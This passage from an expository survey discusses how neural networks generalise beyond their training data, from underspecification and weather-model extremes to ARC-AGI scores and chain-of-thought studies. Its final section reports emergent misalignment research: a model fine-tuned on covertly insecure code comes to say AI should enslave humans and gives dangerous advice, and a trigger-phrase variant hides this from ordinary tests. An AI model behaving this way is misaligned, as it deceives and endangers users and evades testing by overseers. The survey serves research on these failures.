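| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fall in average accuracy is the familiar effect of distribution shift. The variation between copies, shown in brackets, is the effect of underspecification. The ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on the degraded ones. Training on far more images raised BiT's accuracy on every test, but its copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies on images with altered contrast.

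The small variation in ObjectNet scores is misleading, because copies with nearly equal scores can make different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ordinary images from the same classes. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since two networks that both misclassify an image can choose different wrong classes.

The team's second case was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUC varied more among the copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Small samples produce more variation by chance, and there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test. Allowing for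 this, D'Amour and colleagues calculated that so large a difference would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard results to choose between them.

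A similar experiment with a network for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied among the copies for several skin types, but only one type showed variation that was hard to attribute to sampling noise, and the team describe that result as exploratory.

Later work has found the same pattern in speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six training runs of a speech model that started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out recordings from the training source, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. They differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, where the run that did best on the training source did worst.

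Training many copies of a network from different random seeds and keeping the one that tests best works for some tasks but not others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this approach for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no small change would alter the answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the results on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6% across seeds, so the best copies on one set were also among the best on the other. The correlation was as low as 31.1% for networks trained on images of frost on Mars.

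Seeds also complicate comparisons between methods, because a medical-imaging network that beats another by a point may just have had a better seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes seed variation in a calculation of how often claims of superiority are false, and finds that researchers need stronger evidence for these claims than if they ignored seeds. The calculation is a preliminary simulation that takes its estimates of seed variation from earlier studies.

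### Shortcuts in labels and in goals

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Steering by the grass is an example. Networks can take shortcuts for two reasons, which need different remedies.

One reason a network relies on a shortcut is that the shortcut improves its predictions on data from the training source. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photographs did not contain, in which case a network would have to use the ink to reach the lowest possible expected error on such photographs. Training with a different random seed or on more photographs of the same kind would not help. Someone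 would have to remove the ink or collect photographs taken before doctors marked the lesions.

The other reason is underspecification, which is probably what happened to Pomerleau. The edges of the road would have guided the Humvee as well as the grass did, so a network could have learned to follow them without losing accuracy on ordinary roads. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that in such cases, pushing networks towards the intended rule need not lower their scores on the ordinary test.

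The same problem can affect what a network's actions achieve. In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions, and training adjusts its weights to increase a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on CoinRun, a computer game in which a character avoids monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

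"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward throughout training. The networks learned the second, plausibly because moving right was useful at almost every moment, whereas the coin came into view only near the end. "Goal" here describes the character's behaviour and does not imply that the network has anything like an intention.

Pomerleau saw his network's failure immediately because it could no longer steer at the bridge. The CoinRun networks still moved skilfully but went to the wrong place. This kind of failure could do more damage in a system that acts in the world, because an observer has less reason to intervene when the system behaves competently. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. A few examples can therefore distinguish between two rules, but someone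 must first realise that the ordinary examples fit both.

### When is an input outside the data?

"Outside the training data" is hard to define in general, even though a bridge is obviously unlike an ordinary road. One common definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In a plane, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. On this definition, a network interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it.

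Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed where this leads in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is unlikely to fall inside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about

2^(d/2) / d

of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. For 200, it is about 6 × 10²⁷. Every added dimension gives the new point more directions in which it can lie beyond all the others. A small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions, so practically every new photograph lies outside the hull of any feasible training set. Since image networks classify most new photographs correctly, being outside the hull does not in itself make a prediction unreliable.

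Chollet replies that the relevant space is the one the network has learned. Suppose all the inputs lie on a circle. A new point on the circle is always outside the convex hull of the training points, however many there are, because the straight line between two neighbours passes inside the circle. But if we describe each point by its angle, the new point lies between two neighbours, and we can predict its answer from theirs. Chollet argues that training finds something like the angle, and that the network interpolates along it.

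Balestriero and his co-authors had also examined the learned coordinates of image networks, and found that new images usually lay outside the hull there too when they used many coordinates at once. This doesn't refute Chollet, because the learned sheet may itself be curved, and then the hull is misleading in the same way as it is for the circle. Chollet's distinction fits the success of image networks better, but it offers no ready way to tell in advance which inputs are safe, because the learned space comes from the same training as the rest of the network. If Pomerleau's network represented roads by the grass beside them, its learned space had no suitable place for a bridge.

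### Straight lines and constant answers

The shape of a ReLU network's surface far from the data is easier to describe. In the earlier pump network, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, a positive output means "will fail". If a pump is t units hotter than normal and shakes t units more, the output is 2t − 1, which is 19 at t = 10 and 199 at t = 100. If a pump is cooler and steadier than normal, the output is −1 however large the difference, so the network predicts that a frozen, motionless pump will keep running. Neither prediction is based on evidence about such pumps.

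Every ReLU network eventually becomes straight along any ray, because it has a finite number of units and beyond some point none of them switches on or off. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a theory of very wide networks, together with experiments, to show that the outputs of fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach straight lines soon after the training data end. If a network fits y = x² between −1 and 1 and then continues with the slope it has at the edge, it predicts 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9.

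Such a network can extrapolate correctly if the true relation is a straight line and the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest building known curvature into the network's inputs or design. For example, a network that receives x² as an input has only a straight line left to learn. Hasson's sine-wave network had no curvature built in this way, which is consistent with its failure outside the training range.

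In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. If 90% of the scans in a training set are healthy, for example, that answer is a 90% probability of "healthy".

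The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance. Xu and colleagues moved along rays, where the input numbers grow without limit and the outputs grow with them. Pixel brightness has a maximum, and an unfamiliar image tends to produce weaker activity in the later layers, so the constants added there have more influence on the output. Developers can use this drift towards a constant output by choosing a loss for which that output is a cautious answer. But the drift is only a tendency, and the networks in the previous section confidently misclassified portraits of blond men, which combined familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

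### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting provides a large practical test. AI weather models are networks that use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state several hours later, then repeat the step to forecast further ahead. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from 1979 onwards. On average they now match or beat physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air and heat.

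Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on weather beyond the historical range. They found the most extreme values from 1979 to 2017 for each month in each cell of a global grid, then collected every later case over land that exceeded them. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics model.

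Across all 2020 weather, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, and all of them forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time, especially the shortest. The AI models also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if a soft cap held their forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. The results were similar for 2018 and for operational versions of two of the models. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly.

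Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in Zhang's study were trained to minimise squared error, so each estimates the average outcome, which is less extreme than many of the outcomes that go into it. HRES instead gives one possible course of the weather.

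Suppose temperatures vary around the local average with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and a physics-based forecast gives the true departure from average plus a random error of 2.5 °C, both following bell curves. To minimise the average squared error, we should multiply the forecast departure by 0.8. This lowers the typical error over all days from 2.5 °C to 2.2 °C. But on a day 15 °C above average, the adjusted forecast predicts, on average, only 12 °C above average. Its typical error that day is 3.6 °C, while that of the raw forecast is still 2.5 °C, even though both use the same information. The adjusted forecast falls short by an average of a fifth of the true departure, so the shortfall grows in proportion to it, much like the errors that Zhang and colleagues interpreted as a failure to extrapolate.

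This weakens the argument from growing errors, but Zhang and colleagues had other evidence. They raised and lowered all of a model's forecasts together and measured, at each setting, what share of actual records the model predicted and what share of its predicted records were real. Raising the forecasts should offset much of the shortfall caused by averaging, yet HRES still did better than GraphCast.

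Zhang and colleagues also expected probabilistic AI models, which produce a range of possible outcomes, to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues tested two of these models on heat over land in 2022. They compared them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs, using both the raw ensemble and a version with a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it didn't.

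| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the raw ensemble, 3 days ahead | Actual records for each one expected, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every run, 12 hours to 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Raw physics ensemble | n/a | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The raw physics ensemble missed many records completely. The correction fixed most of those misses but made the ensemble predict too many records. The two AI models had the best balance between missing records and predicting too many.

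The choice of reference data affects these rankings. The main comparison used the European Centre's operational analysis, on which both AI models had received extra training. This analysis and ERA5 each contained more than 600,000 records for 2022, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7% to 19%, but they still missed about half of the station records, while the physics ensemble missed 62–63%.

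Wessel and colleagues have shown that AI models can forecast record heat better than an operational physics ensemble, at least for one year and one variable. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a limit on extrapolation. A local record may not require extrapolation, because the network may have trained on similar heat somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues found an average of more than 200 record-hot land cells at each time they examined in 2020, so most global weather maps contain something new if a local record counts as new.

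### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Testing extrapolation directly requires controlling what the network trains on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This eliminated roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then trained five networks, with different starting weights, on each of three datasets: the reduced data, the full data, and the full data minus the same number of samples chosen at random, with the strong storms kept.

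They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they tended to make the storms too weak. The networks trained without strong storms followed a growing storm for about a day, but then their forecast pressure levelled off, barely going below 980. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. Their forecasts of ordinary weather and of the storms' tracks were about as good as those of the other networks, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

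In a further experiment, the team removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. Networks trained on strong Atlantic storms but none from the western Pacific could forecast many strong Pacific storms, and the reverse was also true, though they did less well than networks trained on both. Training on strong storms that work in the same way helped, even when those storms were in another ocean. All the networks had also trained on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, but this was not enough by itself. Those systems get their energy in a different way and have a different relation between pressure and wind.

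This is the clearest evidence that such a network does not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, because the experiment changes the training data and keeps almost everything else fixed. However, it covers only one model and one kind of event.

The same mechanism may explain how GraphCast predicted an unusually heavy storm in Dubai. In April 2024 the storm brought an average of 60 millimetres of rain to the city and its surroundings in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted 55 millimetres five days ahead, though the highest figure for the area in its training data was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that the training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, with as much rain or more. They suggest that GraphCast learned from these storms and applied what it learned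 to Dubai, which they call translocation. They also showed that its Dubai forecast drew on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This is indirect evidence, because a direct test would have required retraining GraphCast without the other storms, which was too expensive.

Fuxi had trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, yet its forecast five days ahead stayed below 33 millimetres. Having useful examples from elsewhere in the training data therefore does not guarantee that a network will apply them, and the difference must come from how the network was designed or trained. GraphCast did poorly on storms with more than 90 millimetres of rain, which are rare anywhere in the hemisphere.

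Newer probabilistic models have improved forecasts of storm tracks much more than forecasts of storm strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared in 2025. But FGN's peak winds were too weak in the earlier part of the forecasts, while the physics ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference. A cyclone's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, so forecasting it well requires little extrapolation. The weak peak winds may also come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds.

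Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics and AI models in parallel for now. They also suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, since a physics model can produce plausible storms stronger than any on record. A network trained on those storms would no longer have to extrapolate to them, but it would learn the simulation's errors.

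## Do large language models generalise beyond their training data?

Sun and colleagues could test a weather model on storms stronger than any in its training data because they had the data and could remove the strong storms. Hardly anyone can do this with a large language model. These models train on a large part of the public web, and most developers do not publish what they used. When a model solves a problem that looks new, outsiders usually cannot check whether it trained on something similar. This has prolonged an old disagreement about how far these models generalise.

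### Chollet's argument and two replies

In his 2017 essay on the Keras blog, Chollet distinguished local from extreme generalisation. A network generalises locally if its answers make sense only for inputs close to its training examples. Extreme generalisation means coping with a situation unlike any earlier one, using little or no new data. In his example of a Moon landing, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, whereas engineers can work them out from physics and succeed within a few attempts.

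According to *Deep Learning with Python*, training a language model stores millions of small text-processing programs in its weights, and a prompt retrieves one of them. On this account, the model can blend neighbouring programs but cannot assemble a new one for a new problem, so its success depends on how familiar a problem is and hardly at all on how complex it is. For example, for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, which is the right answer to a well-known trick question about one kilo of each. The book also says that language models add numbers with about 70% accuracy when they cannot run code, and do better with common digits. This pattern would be expected if the models blended remembered sums instead of carrying digits correctly.

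One reply is that most of this is true but doesn't matter much. If the training data are broad enough, most questions people ask will be close to at least one training example, as Hasson and colleagues argued for networks in general. A bolder reply is that broad training also produces reusable procedures, which work on inputs unlike any of the examples. If only the first reply is right, a language model should still fail on a problem that is easy for people but not close to anything in the training data.

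### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

Chollet built a test of this kind, ARC-AGI, in 2018 and 2019. Each task shows three or four pairs of grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and no task requires knowledge learned at school.

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, base language models, which answer without first reasoning at length, grew about 50,000-fold. *Deep Learning with Python* reports that their scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, which does reason at length before it answers. It scored 76% at about $200 per task, and 88% at over $20,000 per task. The book calls this the first sign in an AI model of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. It attributes the result to test-time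 adaptation, in which a system works on the particular problem after training has ended, for instance by searching through possible lines of reasoning.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Base models scored about 0% and o3 scored only in the low double digits at a reasonable cost. The book concluded that solving it would need something beyond existing test-time adaptation methods. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

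ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player uses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

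If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and a model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. A model that completed every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would get a total of 63%, so a total of 63% does not mean that a model completed 63% of the games.

| Model | Result published | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored in April | Standard | 0.50% |
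| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The last two rows show the same model in different harnesses. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long.

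In July, OpenAI had complained about the older arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while cutting its output to a sixth.

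Some harnesses do supply the answer. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the strategy came from the people who wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter doesn't supply the answer in this way. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers and rejects software that contains knowledge of the test. But Astra's 99.9% is not comparable with the other models' scores in the table. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

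These results count heavily against the claim that a language model is helpless without a close match in its training data. Astra's weights do not change during a game. It nevertheless worked out unfamiliar rules, wrote them down in a compact notation of its own and planned with them. At its maximum reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. (The launch scoring used a stricter human baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players.)

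Chollet can reply that this is test-time adaptation, which he had said was missing, and that is fair for base models. But the reasoning models are also fitted networks, so the limits he described apply at most to a single pass through a network. Astra's results support this reading, since with the same weights its score depended greatly on what the harness let it keep from earlier moves. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", changing the harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%.

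The scores are weaker evidence about whether the model can learn from little experience. Action counts measure what a player does in the game but not what the model trained on beforehand, and Chollet's definition of intelligence includes both. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

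### Contamination and the meaning of "new"

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions and was trained on a quarter of the test's questions and their answers. If it gets all of those right, its score will be 0.75 × 60% + 25%, or 70%. Adding more test questions of the same kind does not correct this error, and the margin of error calculated for held-out tests does not account for it.

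Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions. Translations, paraphrases and discussions of a question are harder to find, and outsiders usually can't search the data at all. One remedy is to write new questions that match those in an old test. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. A model can therefore have real skill even if its score on an old test is inflated.

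Correcting a model's failures causes a similar problem. *Deep Learning with Python* says that more than 25,000 people work full time on reviewing models' failures and writing better answers. Once a company has trained its model on the steel-and-feathers question, a correct answer no longer shows whether the model can handle unfamiliar variations of familiar riddles. The book says that small changes to a question whose answer has been corrected can make the failure return.

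ARC Prize keeps its main test games unpublished, which protects against training on exact copies, but it can't keep the type of game secret. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and so could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the test's own games. Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some support to this suspicion. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

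Training on similar puzzles makes the test games less new to the model, and nobody outside the company can say by how much. The same doubt applies to Astra, which OpenAI released six months after the format became public. Such training is not cheating, since people also get better at puzzles by doing them.

### Chain of thought on an artificial language

Researchers can avoid contamination by training a model from scratch on data they made themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this to study chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Their inputs were short strings of letters, and their main experiments used two operations. One rotates each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task named two operations,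 and the model had to write the string after each.

On combinations that were in the training data, the models were right every time. On other combinations, the results were as follows.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
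| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Rotating and shifting APPLE gives CCYRN in either order, which explains the last two rows. The models applied the operations in the order they had trained on, so they wrote the wrong intermediate string but reached the right answer. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the steps written before it were correct.

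In the first two rows, the models took the first step correctly and then went wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that the models followed the most similar combination from training. In the training data, whenever a shift came first, the next operation was a rotation, so "after a shift, rotate" fitted every example as well as "carry out the second operation named". This is underspecification again. The team removed it with a further round of training in which examples of the missing combination made up only 0.015% of the data, and the models learned the combination quickly.

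Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained only on one-step tasks could not do two-step tasks, and those trained only on two-step tasks could not do one-step tasks.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning largely reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down under moderate shifts away from that data. They support this with an upper limit on the error that rises with the distance between the training and test distributions, as in the adaptation bound. But a high upper limit doesn't establish that the error is high. The inequality as stated also doesn't account for a learner choosing its function after seeing the data.

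The experiments are better evidence, but their scope is narrow. In the most extreme condition, the models scored 0% on an operation that was absent from their training data. No learner could have done better, because nothing in the data indicated what the operation's name meant. Even the fairer conditions had only four possible combinations, and the models were trained on at most three of them. A person shown only those three might also be unsure what the fourth should be.

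A common objection to such studies is that their models are too small. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and all of them behaved in much the same way. The team found similar trends when they fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. These results make it less likely that size alone would solve the problem. A more serious objection is that training on a huge range of tasks produces general procedures, and an experiment with two operations doesn't include that range. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language may not capture the richness of real text, and that nobody can measure how far a question is from the undisclosed training data of a commercial model.

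### Which procedures extend to longer inputs

How well a transformer handles inputs longer than those it was trained on depends heavily on the task. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. The models did well on tasks such as counting up from one number to another and copying lists without repeated items. They failed on ordinary addition, on copying lists with repeated items, and on parity, the task of determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

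Zhou and colleagues suggest that a transformer tends to extend a task to longer inputs if a short program, built only from operations that are natural for a transformer, can do the task at every length. For example, when a transformer copies a list with no repeated items, it can look in the original list for the item it wrote last and then write the next one, which works for a list of any length. If an item appears twice, this rule does not determine which occurrence to continue from. The model then has to keep track of its position, which is harder to carry over to lengths it was not trained on.

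This also explains why the way a problem is written matters. To add two numbers, a model has to match digits of the same place value, and it writes the leading digit first, before it has dealt with the carries from the right. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the digits and added markers to show which belonged together, the models could add numbers longer than those they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues cite a related result from *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), which gives digits of the same place value the same position label inside the network. A transformer trained this way on sums of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers.

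*Deep Learning with Python* says that a continuous geometric transformation is very poorly suited to step-by-step logic such as carrying, and that transformers therefore guess sums from nearby ones. The results for 200-digit sums show that this is not true of all transformers. They are consistent with a weaker version of the claim, because ordinary training on sums did not produce the right procedure. In both studies, people who already understood addition had to arrange the input or the network so that this procedure became the easy one to learn.

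### Predicting orbits without recovering Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

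They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly, although a model that already represented this law should need few examples. The team also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a simpler learner that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

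Part of the task may have been impossible. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the model could hardly have inferred it from a record of positions. The simpler learner had the masses as inputs, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But the missing masses don't explain why most of the formulas left out the distance, which the model could have worked out from the positions.

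Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When the team fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, the board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. To predict the next move, a model only needs to distinguish positions that have different legal moves. The models appear to have learned roughly as much about the board as their training task required.

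Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit result to specific design choices. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were adjacent. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not compute distances. Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training, which kept small errors from building up over a long forecast. Their model then predicted orbits well, but by Kepler's method. Linear combinations of its internal values gave the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well.

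They got Newton's law by limiting the model to the last two positions. The reason is visible in an approximation for a small time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM / r³) × current × Δt².

Here M is the sun's mass, and positions are measured from the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions has no long history to fit an ellipse to, so it has to compute something equivalent to the last term to predict accurately. The force could be read from this network's internal values with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when the network could use 100 positions.

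This is good evidence that transformers can represent a physical law. It also strengthens the original worry, because the models with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately. A developer who picked the best predictor would have picked a model that had learned Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which a scientist studying an unknown law would not. They also simplified the task by giving every sun the same mass, and they looked for the force inside the model instead of adapting the model to new problems as Vafa's team had done. They suggest that the Newtonian model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

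### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiments so far mostly show models generalising less than their developers hoped, but fine-tuning can also make a model generalise much further than anyone intended. In their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people who asked innocent questions. It did so in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, and in about 6% of its answers to a broader set that the team had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o never did so on the selected questions.

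The effect did not appear in a model that the team fine-tuned on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code with user requests that said it was for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the flawed code being a reply to someone who had not asked for flaws and would not notice them. In a further experiment, the team included the flaws only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave the disturbing answers only when the phrase was present, so an ordinary test without it would have missed them.

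Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take part in dangerous sports. Up to 40% of responses were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model as small as half a billion parameters.

One proposed mechanism is that the model has internal features that distinguish the many kinds of speaker in its training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can then reduce the loss by strengthening a feature for a malicious speaker, which affects answers on every subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, gives evidence for this. It identifies a direction in the model's internal activity associated with toxic characters in the original training text. Strengthening this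 direction produced the harmful behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. Fine-tuning the affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour.

This leaves open why training does not teach the narrow rule, "give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before". Turner, Soligo and their co-workers later trained a model to follow that rule, but only by penalising any change in its answers on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one for the same size of change to the weights, and it was less sensitive to small disturbances. In the volume experiments, these same properties made some exact fits more likely than others. The narrow rule seems to be the more complicated one for the network, even though it looks like the smaller change to a person.

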